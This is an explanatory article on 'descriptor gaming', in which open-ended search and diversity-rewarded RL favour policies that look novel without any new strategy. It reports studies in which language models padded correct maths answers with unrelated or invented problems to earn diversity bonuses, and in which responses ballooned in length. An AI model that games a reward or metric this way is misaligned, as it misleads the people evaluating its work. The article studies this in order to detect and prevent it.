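# Descriptor gaming in open-ended search: how policies can appear novel without a new strategy

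## How open-ended search decides that a policy is new

Open-ended search is a family of methods that aim to keep producing new kinds of solution rather than stop at a single best one, as ordinary optimisation does. It grew out of evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by copying them with changes and selecting among the copies. The candidates are policies, which are the rules by which agents act. A policy can be a neural network that steers a robot, a program that ranks documents, or a language model together with its prompt.

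Most open-ended search systems run the same loop. The system makes a variant of an existing policy and runs the variant on the task. The record of that run, including its text, actions, tool calls and results, is called the trajectory or rollout. A function called the behavioural descriptor turns the trajectory into a label or a short list of numbers. The system compares this descriptor value with those of earlier policies. It keeps the variant if the value is new, or if the variant has higher quality than the policy with the closest value. The kept policies form the archive.

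This loop uses only a policy's descriptor to decide whether the policy is new. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) writes the descriptor as a function $\mathrm{desc}: \Pi \to \mathcal{B}$ from the set of policies to a behaviour space $\mathcal{B} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^k$. The dimension $k$ is usually small, because an archive that divides each dimension into intervals grows exponentially with $k$. The descriptor therefore omits much of what a policy does, and somebody has to choose the few numbers it includes.

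### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed a search that ignores quality and rewards only difference. Their target was deception, the situation in which the way to a goal first leads away from it, so that a search rewarded for getting closer ends up stuck. Novelty search scores a policy $x$ by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in descriptor space (this $k$ is a count of neighbours and has nothing to do with the number of dimensions above):

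$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour in the current population and archive combined. The experimenter picks a distance measure that suits the task. With $k = 3$ and neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 7, the novelty is 4. A policy whose novelty exceeds a set threshold enters the archive permanently, and the most novel policies become parents of the next variants. As a region of descriptor space fills up, novelty scores there fall and the search moves elsewhere.

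Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. The descriptor was the robot's final position, regardless of its route. Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the same evolutionary algorithm solved it in 3 of 40 when rewarded for ending near the goal.

Final position suited the maze task because a robot that keeps ending up in new places will eventually reach the exit. *Quality Diversity* (2016), a later comparison of fifteen search variants, tested a less helpful descriptor, the compass direction the robot faced most often in each fifth of its run. On two larger mazes, every search driven by this descriptor alone did worse at finding solutions than plain goal-seeking, while searches that used final position did better than goal-seeking.

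### MAP-Elites, coverage and QD-score

Novelty search gives no credit for doing a task well. Quality-diversity algorithms bring quality back, but only as a contest among policies that behave alike. A widely used one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The user chooses a quality measure and a few dimensions of interest, then cuts each dimension into intervals. The result is a grid of cells, and each cell holds at most one policy. The algorithm runs as follows:

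1. Generate a batch of random policies, run them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. Where several land in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a modified copy of the policy in it.
3. Run the copy and record its quality and its descriptor.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell has an occupant, replace it only if the copy is better.
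5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

In step 4, the algorithm always keeps a mediocre policy that lands in an empty cell, but discards a good policy that lands in the cell of a slightly better one. A lineage of policies can therefore gain more from moving to a different cell than from improving.

Coverage, one of two summary statistics that usually accompany an archive of this kind, is the share of cells that are filled. Even a perfect search may not reach 100%, because some cells may be impossible to fill. Mouret and Clune give the example of a combination of height and weight that is physically impossible for a robot. *HMACE* (2026), which evolves heuristics for combinatorial optimisation, cautions that higher coverage is not always better, since an archive may already hold the useful kinds of behaviour before the grid is full.

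The other statistic, the QD-score, adds up the quality of every policy in the archive $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{QD}(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{filled cells}} f(\mathcal{A}[c])$$

where $f(\mathcal{A}[c])$ is the quality of the policy in cell $c$. *GAE* (2026), a program-search system for scientific discovery, points out that this sum can never fall under the MAP-Elites update rule. (That holds as long as no quality score is negative.) A curve of QD-score that climbs and then levels off is therefore the least one should expect from any run, whatever the archive contains.

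Coverage and QD-score can diverge widely. The compass descriptor in *Quality Diversity* takes one of four values in each fifth of the run, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cells. A perfect solution scores 1,000, so the maximum QD-score is 1,024,000. In three of the twenty MAP-Elites runs on the smallest maze, the algorithm reached 100% coverage but scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Many cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end for the whole run, each facing a different sequence of directions.

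### What descriptors look like in practice

The classic example is *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), which described the gait of a six-legged robot by the proportion of time that each leg touches the ground. Each proportion takes one of five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible cells. The search stored about 13,000 gaits, filling roughly 83% of the cells. When the experimenters damaged the robot, it tried promising stored gaits until one worked. With one middle leg missing, the gaits that still performed well included ones that had hardly used that leg. Foot contact is a good descriptor here because it is hard to change the numbers without changing how the robot walks, or the reverse.

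Descriptors for programs are often much cruder. In *RankEvolve*, Nian, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite Python programs of about 300 lines that rank documents for a search query. Their archive's two axes are code length and edit distance, which measures how much a program's text would have to change to turn it into others in the population. Each axis has 12 intervals, giving 144 cells, and the system keeps three such grids in parallel. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) also uses source length. Its second axis is the distance between code embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes from a text so that similar texts lie close together. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), one axis counts the nodes in a reward program's syntax tree, the branching structure into which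 a compiler parses code, and the other counts the inputs that the agent observes. Length, edit distance and node count can all be computed without running the program. They describe how it is written, so the label "behavioural" fits them only loosely.

For agents built on language models, the usual material is a tally of actions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, evolved prompt templates for an agent that moves objects around a simulated environment. They placed each template on two axes:

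$$b_{\text{int}} = \frac{N_{\text{interact}}}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad b_{\text{goal}} = \frac{N_{\text{adv}}}{N_{\text{adv}} + N_{\text{reg}} + N_{\text{rep}} + \epsilon}$$

The first axis is the share of actions that gather information. The second compares actions that advance the task ($N_{\text{adv}}$) with those that backtrack ($N_{\text{reg}}$) or repeat something of little value ($N_{\text{rep}}$); $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second is harder to measure because someone must decide which actions count as progress, while the first needs only a list of action types.

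*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a finer tally for household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld. One descriptor sorts actions into 15 types, such as going somewhere or opening a container, by matching the first words of each action's text. It records the share of each type, but not which objects or rooms are involved. Another descriptor covers only movement, recording how an agent's moves are divided among the places it visits.

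Where no count seems adequate, a second language model can supply the label. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, asked a model whether a short story was romance or horror and whether its ending was happy or tragic. A model can also decide whether a candidate is new. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether to admit it. The archive kept growing throughout the runs, but the average distance in meaning between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. *QD-Rec* attributes this to later entries being distinct ideas inside the region that the archive already spans. That may well be right, and the average distance need not rise when good new ideas fall between old ones, but restatements of old ideas would also make the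 archive grow with little change in average distance.

### The same descriptors as a training reward

Much of the evidence on false novelty in language models comes from reinforcement learning, which usually involves no archive. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In the group-based form, the model attempts the same task $G$ times, and each attempt, called a rollout, receives a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group average, then makes the choices in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

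A diversity reward adds a term for being unlike the rest. In a simple version, rollout $i$ with task score $q_i$ and descriptor $b_i$ receives

$$r_i = q_i + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{dist}(b_i, b_j)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much difference is worth. The sum closely resembles the novelty formula of Lehman and Stanley, with the other members of the group in place of the nearest neighbours. The action and location tallies from ALFWorld serve in this kind of training.

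When all $G$ rollouts solve the task, the $q_i$ are equal and cancel out when each rollout is compared with the group average. Only the descriptor term then determines which rollouts the model learns to imitate. This may happen often on easy tasks.

Archive search methods such as MAP-Elites store separate policies, so they can keep a useless variant indefinitely without affecting the others, unless it is used as a parent. A diversity reward changes the weights of one model, so an easy way of looking different can spread to everything the model writes. Because of this difference, a finding from one setting is a reason to look for the same effect in the other, but doesn't establish that it occurs there.

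### Descriptor gaming

Descriptor gaming occurs when search or training favours a change in a policy's descriptor without a corresponding change in its strategy. Strategy here means how a policy solves the task, described at the level where people would call two solutions the same or different. The term "descriptor gaming" is not established in the literature, and researchers who encounter the effect tend to describe it in terms of their own method.

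In *RankEvolve*, Nian and colleagues started from a standard ranking formula and raised the target score from 40.30 to 44.58 over 293 search steps. Suppose the language model had then added to the winning program 100 lines of code that never run. The program would rank documents identically, but it would be longer and its text would differ more from the rest of the population, so it could land in an empty cell. The archive would then accept it, and the QD-score would rise by 44.58, compared with 4.28 for replacing the original formula with the evolved one in a single cell.

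In an early experiment, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze, so that the robot could drive off into unlimited empty ground. They suspected that in such a space "it may be trivial to create variations of policies that appear novel", since a robot that leaves at a slightly different angle ends in a new place without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search had solved the closed maze in almost every run, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100. Goal-seeking search solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, so opening the maze did not make it the better choice. Lehman and Stanley counted solved mazes but did not sort the wandering robots by strategy, so their explanation is likely but was not measured directly.

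Gaming is easy to confuse with a descriptor that is too coarse. A coarse descriptor gives the same value to policies that differ, which makes an archive look less diverse than it is. Lehman and Stanley call this conflation, and found that the harm depends on which policies are merged. When they divided the closed maze into a grid of 16 squares and recorded only the robot's final square, the search took about three times as long but still succeeded. When the descriptor was the distance from the goal, which gives the same value to robots in opposite corners of the maze, the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A descriptor can be both gameable and too coarse. Code length, for example, changes when a program is padded but not when its algorithm is replaced by a different one of the same length.

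Random variation between runs can also inflate an archive by itself. Many policies act partly by chance, so a single unchanged policy can produce different descriptors on two attempts. More sampling reduces this noise. For the descriptors in *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the probability of a given error in the distance between two policies shrinks exponentially as the number of sampled rollouts and the size of the embedding grow. Extra sampling doesn't reduce gaming, because a program with 100 idle lines has them on every run.

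A policy can game its descriptor without intending to fool its evaluator. In an archive search, it is enough that some variants happen to differ on the surface and that the update rule keeps them. In reinforcement learning, it is enough that longer or oddly formatted rollouts repeatedly receive slightly more reward than their neighbours. A ranking program has no aims, yet its descriptor can change in this way as easily as that of a large language model.

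## Why a descriptor can change while the strategy stays the same

The descriptor and the strategy are two different functions of the same trajectory. Each trajectory $\tau$ has a descriptor $d(\tau)$ (here, the cell it falls in), a strategy $s(\tau)$ and a quality $q(\tau)$. A search system computes $d$ and $q$ automatically for every variant, but it doesn't compute $s$. People could work out the strategy by reading the trajectory, but a run produces far more trajectories than anyone reads.

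### The condition for gaming

Suppose an edit to a policy changes its trajectory from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. Call it a surface edit if

$$d(\tau') \neq d(\tau), \qquad s(\tau') = s(\tau), \qquad q(\tau') = q(\tau).$$

Gaming is possible when surface edits exist and when the search comes across them more easily than it comes across new strategies.

Surface edits would be impossible if the descriptor $d$ depended only on the strategy, so that $d(\tau) = g(s(\tau))$ for some function $g$, because two trajectories with the same strategy would always share a cell. Such a descriptor might still be too coarse to separate different strategies. Foot contact on the six-legged robot comes close to this form, but code length doesn't.

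How easily the search finds surface edits depends on how it makes variants. Let $p_{\text{surf}}$ be the chance that a variant is a surface edit that reaches an empty cell, and $p_{\text{new}}$ the chance that it is a working new strategy that reaches one. For every new strategy, the archive gains on average $p_{\text{surf}}/p_{\text{new}}$ surface copies, which is 40 with made-up values of 0.2 and 0.005.

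In most systems, changing a descriptor is probably much easier than finding a new strategy, which requires getting several parts right at once. A surface edit can change the descriptor as long as it leaves the working parts alone. For example, adding a one-sentence request for more detail to an agent's prompt can lengthen every answer it gives.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts of evolved programs and robots that surprised the people running the experiments. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler for evolution than achieving what the experimenter wanted. They chose the accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how common loopholes are.

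A search can favour a behaviour because it is easy to find. For example, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers with small corrections to either side, but some of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning in loops. An extremely large part of the search space produces spinning, while only a tiny part produces the textbook steering. Spinning was a real, robust strategy, so this was not gaming. But surface variants of a working policy are also usually very plentiful, which makes them easy to find.

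### Why selection keeps surface edits

MAP-Elites always keeps a surface edit that reaches an empty cell. Because the algorithm picks parents at random from the filled cells, each new cell a strategy fills makes that strategy more likely to supply the next parent. If one strategy holds 40 of 41 filled cells, it supplies the parent in about 98% of steps.

Surface copies also block new strategies found later. Suppose copies of a strategy with quality 0.8 fill a region of the grid, and a new strategy with quality 0.6 falls in that region. The algorithm discards the new strategy because its cell already holds a better solution, much as an ordinary optimiser would. If the cell had been empty, the algorithm would have kept the new strategy, and later edits might have improved it.

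In a finite grid, surface edits stop gaining new cells once copies of the strategy fill every cell those edits can reach. Novelty search on an unbounded quantity, such as output length, has no such limit because an even longer output is always far from the stored ones.

A quality filter solves part of the problem by keeping out broken outputs that differ only in how they fail. But a surface edit leaves quality unchanged, so it passes the filter whenever its parent does. The filter can even increase the share of copies, because untried methods often fail at first. Suppose 100 padded copies and 10 attempts at new strategies reach empty cells. If 90 of the copies and one of the new attempts pass the task's check, copies outnumber new strategies by 10 to 1 without the filter and by 90 to 1 with it.

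Another option is to penalize the surface feature in the quality score, for example by deducting a little for each tool call. This breaks the condition $q(\tau') = q(\tau)$, but a small deduction may not remove the incentive. Under a diversity reward with weight $\lambda$, an edit that raises a rollout's average distance from the group by $\Delta$ and lowers its task score by $c$ still increases the total reward whenever $\lambda\Delta > c$. Plain MAP-Elites accepts a variant into an empty cell however large the deduction is.

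### A constructed example with 48 cells

An archive for an agent that repairs faulty programs could have three descriptor axes: the length of the agent's report (four bins), the report's format (prose, list or table), and the number of tool calls (one, two, three, or four or more). The grid would then have $4 \times 3 \times 4 = 48$ cells.

Suppose the agent has only one strategy: read the error message, open the file it names and correct the faulty line. Each repair has a quality of 0.8. The agent can describe the repair at any length and in any of the formats, and it can make extra tool calls by reopening the same file. If none of this affects the repair, the one strategy can fill all 48 cells. Coverage is then 100% and the QD-score is $48 \times 0.8 = 38.4$.

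Now suppose another search finds six different strategies, such as writing a new test to isolate the fault or comparing the program with an earlier version. If each also has quality 0.8 and fills one cell, coverage is $6/48 = 12.5\%$ and the QD-score is 4.8. Even if all six had a perfect quality of 1.0, the score would be only 6.0, less than the 6.4 for the single strategy that fills eight cells.

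| Archive | Filled cells | Coverage | QD-score | False novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy in every cell | 48 | 100% | 38.4 | 100% |
| Six strategies, one cell each | 6 | 12.5% | 4.8 | 0% |
| Six strategies, eight cells each | 48 | 100% | 38.4 | 14.9% |

The last column gives the false novelty rate, the share of pairs in different cells that people would call the same strategy. A full archive contains 1,128 pairs, and with six strategies in eight cells each, 168 of them share a strategy. Coverage and QD-score are identical for the two full archives, although one contains six times as many strategies as the other. Only the false novelty rate distinguishes them, and calculating it requires human labels.

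The example assumes that length, format and tool calls can vary freely without affecting quality, which is rarely exactly true. It also assumes that the user wants different strategies. For someone who wanted the same repair explained at every length and in every format, the first archive would be a success. The 100% figure is misleading as a measure of how many ways the agent can repair a program.

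### Images that satisfied a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) give an early and well-known example of an archive with misleading labels in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They ran MAP-Elites with a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as starfish or baseball. Each class had one cell, which kept the image that the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence. The same network therefore supplied both the descriptor and the quality score.

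The more successful version of the search built its images with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Users of Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images become the parents of new ones, had already bred recognisable pictures with CPPNs. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would produce recognisable images too.

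After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was 88.11%, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs, but people could not recognise most of the images. When the search changed pixels individually instead, median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes still scored at least 99%.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image needs only the features that separate its class from the others for a classifier to label it confidently. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one pattern. Removing the extra copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, so the repetition had raised the score.

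These images only partly meet the condition for gaming. If $s$ is the object a person sees, $s$ was the same in most cells, because no object was recognisable, while $d$ ranged over hundreds of classes. But the patterns varied widely, and similar ones appeared mainly in related classes, such as three kinds of lizard. The labels misdescribed how the images differed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the images could have been near-copies, since earlier work had shown that an imperceptible change can switch a network's label. A likely reason they weren't is that random mutations seldom make the precise change needed to flip a label.

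Attempts to repair the classifier had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with the fooling images in a class of their own, and a new search then reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into a class for CPPN images, because it had learned to recognise CPPN images in general, not just the unrecognisable ones. With a simpler classifier for handwritten digits, the search still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. When the confidence of three different networks was averaged, the search still reached at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 classes.

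### Innovation Engines and a survey of people

In *Innovation Engines*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) ran an evolutionary search and used a trained network to judge which results were new and good. The network replaced a hand-written measure of difference. Pixel distance, for instance, would be a poor way to find new pictures, because two frames of television static differ at almost every pixel but look the same to a viewer.

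Lehman, Risi and Clune (2016), in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, extended the approach from pictures to solid objects. Their system rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences, so an object had to score well from every angle. They expected that some classes might depend on background, as when a network recognises a fish only against blue. In one test they let the background colour evolve with the object, and confidence rose significantly, so an object's score depended partly on its background.

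They then asked 23 people to answer 20 questions. In each question, people ranked three evolved objects by how closely they resembled a named class. The classifier had given one object high confidence for that class and another moderate confidence. The third was a distractor that had scored highly for a different class. People ranked the high-confidence and moderate-confidence objects significantly above the distractors, and the group's top choice was never a distractor.

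The survey is good evidence that classifier labels can be meaningful to people even after a search has optimised against them, but the test was lenient. The questions covered only classes where the search had succeeded, and in the longer of the reported runs, fewer than a fifth of the cells reached an average confidence above 0.85. People also knew which class to look for, and it is easier to judge which of two objects looks more like a banana than to recognise a banana unprompted.

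### A robot that walked without its feet

The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues is a contrasting case. MAP-Elites filled an archive cell that required a gait in which no foot ever touches the ground, though the team had assumed nothing could fill it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount that when the team watched the video, they saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

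Both $d$ and $s$ changed, even though the gait looks like a trick, since anyone watching would call it a different way of walking. A result that seems surprising or even absurd to an experimenter is therefore weak evidence of gaming. The gait does undermine one use of the descriptor. Low foot contact was supposed to suggest that the robot could manage without a leg, but a robot on its elbows presumably still needs working legs. So a descriptor can register a real change in strategy and still lead people to the wrong conclusion about it.

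A second such archive came from a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The experimenters disabled its gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to strike the box so that it forced the gripper open and lodged inside, which let the arm carry it to many new positions. Again, the new descriptor values came from a new method, as is easy to confirm by watching the arm.

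### Goodhart's law and learned judges

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) make a general argument against hand-written measures of novelty and interest. They consider an agent that picks its own training tasks from an endless supply. A common approach is to choose tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This filters out tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it leaves countless trivial variations, such as laying out silverware in slightly different arrangements. They argue that novelty formulas don't solve this problem because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent could satisfy such a formula with "superficially different but ultimately trivial solutions". They propose asking a language model instead, since it has learned from human writing what people find interesting.

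The first half of the argument is a persuasive warning, but it is too broad to be a general rule. The robot's final position was a target in both Lehman and Stanley's closed maze and their open one, yet it worked well only in the closed maze. Goodhart's law alone doesn't predict that difference. The condition for gaming comes closer to predicting it, because it depends on how many surface edits a particular environment allows and how easily the search finds them.

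The evidence for using a language model as a judge comes mainly from Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones that repeated them, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. When GPT-3 labelled a task boring, the system cut its chance of selection by a factor of 1,000.

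With random selection, the agent learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks. Selecting by learning progress raised this to 9, and adding the judgement of a language model, GPT-3, raised it to 14. A judge given the correct labels did hardly any better than GPT-3. In a variant of the experiment, the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", which change only the task's description. The language model still gave a significant advantage.

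That variant comes closest to descriptor gaming, but it tests only whether the judge can recognise trivial differences. Zhang and colleagues fixed the list of tasks beforehand, and no search was looking for tasks that the judge would wrongly accept. A learned judge is also a measure, so Goodhart's law applies once a search optimises against it.

Later systems put the judge inside the search loop. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model invents new tasks, and a judge compares each one with the most similar archived tasks to decide whether it is interestingly new. The model then uses accepted tasks as material for later ones, so if the judge wrongly accepts a type of task, the model can produce more of that type.

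Judges do seem to become less reliable under this kind of pressure. Bradley and colleagues found that a language model's quality ratings of evolved stories and opinion pieces mostly matched people's ratings, but matched them less well for texts rated between 0.995 and 1. They suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model overrates. This finding concerns quality rather than novelty, but the same kind of model also assigned texts to cells in their system.

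*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) returned to Picbreeder, replacing the website's human users with a model that takes both images and text. The project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, reports each archive's visual coverage, which is how widely its images spread in a separate network's representation. Human users scored 0.681. The model in its default setting scored 0.614, almost the same as choosing images at random (0.612).

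In one run where the model had more of its earlier choices in memory, the list of top-rated images filled up with soda-can lids seen from above, with titles such as "Pop Top" and "Aluminum Can Top". Each had the maximum rating of 5. Because the list ranks images by rating rather than novelty, this repetition is better evidence that the judge consistently rates one kind of image highly than it is of descriptor gaming.

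Simulating 1,000 different users raised visual coverage to 0.665, close to the human figure. But parts of that archive consisted of fine, repetitive textures that Earle and colleagues compare with the fooling images of 2014. They did not ask people to sort the two archives by what the images show, so it is unclear how much of the added coverage a person would recognise as new pictures.

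## Longer output and padding

Making an output longer is one of the easiest surface edits. A program still works after someone adds a function that nothing calls, and the answer to a maths problem stays correct if more text follows it. Shortening an output is harder, because every working solution needs a minimum amount of text.

Some descriptors measure length directly. Others are meant to measure something else, such as meaning or vocabulary, but also change with length.

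### Descriptors that measure size

Code length or the number of syntax-tree nodes can be a reasonable axis. It lets a short program survive next to a longer one that scores slightly better, and the short program may be easier to understand or a better starting point for further changes. Measuring size also takes very little compute.

When an archive sorts programs by length, padding can spread one algorithm across many intervals. Suppose a ranking program needs at least 150 lines, and the archive has 12 length intervals of 50 lines each. Padded copies of the program can fill nine intervals, from the fourth to the twelfth. A second axis may not help if padding changes it too, as happens with edit distance in *RankEvolve*.

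Counting syntax-tree nodes prevents the simplest kinds of padding. Comments, blank lines and longer variable names change the number of characters but not the tree. But an unused function or a loop that runs zero times still adds nodes.

Padding is harder to spot when length affects a descriptor indirectly. If a descriptor measures length directly, anyone who inspects the archive can see which cells differ only in length.

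### Descriptors that change with length as a side effect

Many systems compare texts by the cosine distance between their embeddings. This distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embedding vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Take two identical answers with the same embedding $a$. Their distance is 0. Now add a different unrelated passage to each, and suppose that half of each embedding comes from the added passage:

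$$e_i = \frac{a + u_i}{2}, \qquad e_j = \frac{a + u_j}{2}$$

Here $a$, $u_i$ and $u_j$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The product $e_i \cdot e_j$ is $1/4$, and each vector has a squared length of $1/2$. The distance is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1/4}{1/2} = 0.5.$$

More generally, if padding contributes a share $w$ of each embedding, the distance is

$$1 - \frac{(1-w)^2}{(1-w)^2 + w^2}.$$

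This gives 0.1 when the share is a quarter and 0.9 when it is three quarters, even though the answers are identical. Real embedding models don't average passages this neatly, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Many also process only the beginning of a long text, so padding after the cut-off has no effect.

Measures that count n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) respond to padding in a similar way. If a 200-word answer matches an earlier one exactly, none of its n-grams are new. If the model adds 200 words of unrelated text, about half are new. A descriptor that uses the share of new n-grams approaches 100% as the padding grows, while one that uses the raw number keeps rising.

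### Correct answers followed by unrelated text

The clearest documented case of padding involves a diversity reward. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained language models with Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). For each prompt, the model writes $k$ responses, and a separate network embeds each one. DQO puts the similarities between all pairs of embeddings into a matrix $L$ and rewards the group according to the determinant of $L$.

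The determinant equals the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span, so it is near zero when one response almost duplicates another. Chen and colleagues preferred it to average distance because a model can get a high average by alternating between two very different answers. They tested both on a model that recommended a city to visit. With average distance, two cities made up 85 of 100 recommendations. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, and the most common made up 45 of the 100.

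The determinant solves the problem of two clusters, but it doesn't protect against padding, because unrelated passages point in many different directions. DQO gives response $i$ the bonus

$$b_i = \log \frac{\det(L + I_k)}{\det(L_{-i} + I_{k-1})},$$

where $L_{-i}$ leaves out response $i$ and the identity matrices $I$ keep the logarithm finite. In most experiments $k$ was 4. Four identical answers would earn about 0.22 each. If each had its own padding, as in the example with $e_i$ and $e_j$, the bonus would rise to about 0.56. Four completely unrelated answers would earn 0.69, so padding alone would capture about 72% of the possible increase.

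The padding appeared when Chen and colleagues trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of short math word problems. They initially used an outcome reward, which checks only the final answer. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which increased its diversity score. In one example, it worked out that a person has 110 coins, marked 110 as its answer, and then started an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. Its output was limited to 256 tokens, which are words or word fragments.

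They then multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that unrelated text would reduce the bonus. But the model switched to text that was superficially related to the prompt. After correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, it invented and solved a problem about how long Bobby walks his dog.

Multiplication was a weak defence, probably because it reduced the reward for padding but still left padded answers scoring higher than unpadded ones. Suppose the prompt's embedding points in the same direction as that of the unpadded answer $a$, and the diversity term is pairwise distance. Identical unpadded answers have a similarity of 1 to the prompt but a distance of 0 from each other, so the product is 0. The padded answers have a similarity of about 0.71 and a distance of 0.5, so the product is about 0.35.

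Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the outcome reward with a reward model, a network that scores response quality. They explain that it evaluates the entire response, so irrelevant text after the answer can lower the score. This works only while the penalty exceeds the gain in diversity, and a policy can learn to exploit a reward model, as it can any learned judge.

Chen and colleagues report that this kind of reward hacking did not occur with the reward model. On GSM8K, DQO raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same (76.3%, against 76.8% without the diversity term). Text after an answer can't solve extra problems, so this gain is unlikely to come from padding. The evidence for the padding itself is thinner, because they illustrate each form with one response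 and don't count how often it occurred.

### Rewarding only correct answers

A correctness gate gives the diversity bonus only to responses that pass the task's check. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one in DIVER, a method for training language models on mathematical problems. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and DIVER measures how much each differs from the others.

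One measure, textual diversity, uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that reflects the share of one text's n-grams that also appear in another:

$$\mathrm{TD}(o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{BLEU}(o_i, o_j)\bigr)$$

The other measure, equational diversity, is the share of formulas in a response that appear in none of the other responses. Padding can raise both measures. If one of eight identical responses doubles its length with entirely unrelated text, its textual diversity rises from 0 to about 0.5. If the added text is another maths problem with as many formulas as the original answer, its equational diversity also rises to 0.5.

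DIVER limits the bonus in several ways. Writing $d_i$ for the diversity score, the total reward is

$$r_i' = r_i + \lambda \cdot \min(d_i, \sigma) \cdot I(r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gate $I(r_i)$ removes the bonus from wrong answers. Clipping at $\sigma = 0.65$ means that diversity beyond this level earns nothing more. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 and falls during training, so the bonus is never more than 0.065.

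Hu and colleagues compared four ways of awarding the bonus:

| Who receives the diversity bonus | Response length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | No explosion | Best of the four |
| All responses | Exploded | Severely degraded |
| Wrong responses only | Exploded | Severely degraded |
| All responses, with a length penalty | Growth reduced | Still poor |

They attribute the growth in length to the larger diversity bonuses the model gets for longer responses. This explanation fits how BLEU and the equation count work.

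Such a small bonus probably does so much damage because the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides each response's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, and one earns a slightly larger diversity bonus than the other seven, which tie. After the division, that response has a score of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ whether its lead was 0.05 or 0.0005. On problems it can't solve, the model therefore learns only from the ungated bonus. The gate gives all eight responses a reward of 0, so none of them gains an advantage.

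The length penalty lowered the reward for long responses, but wrong answers could still earn a bonus by differing in other ways. This would explain why length came under better control while accuracy remained poor.

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the diversity bonus cannot change which policies are optimal. It uses potential-based reward shaping, in which the bonuses along a trajectory cancel out. In a task that ends, they cancel only if the last term is zero. In DIVER the last term is the diversity of the finished response, which their derivation leaves in the total. The more diverse of two correct responses therefore earns more, so the proof does not rule out padding increasing the reward.

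### Why a correct answer was enough in one case but not the other

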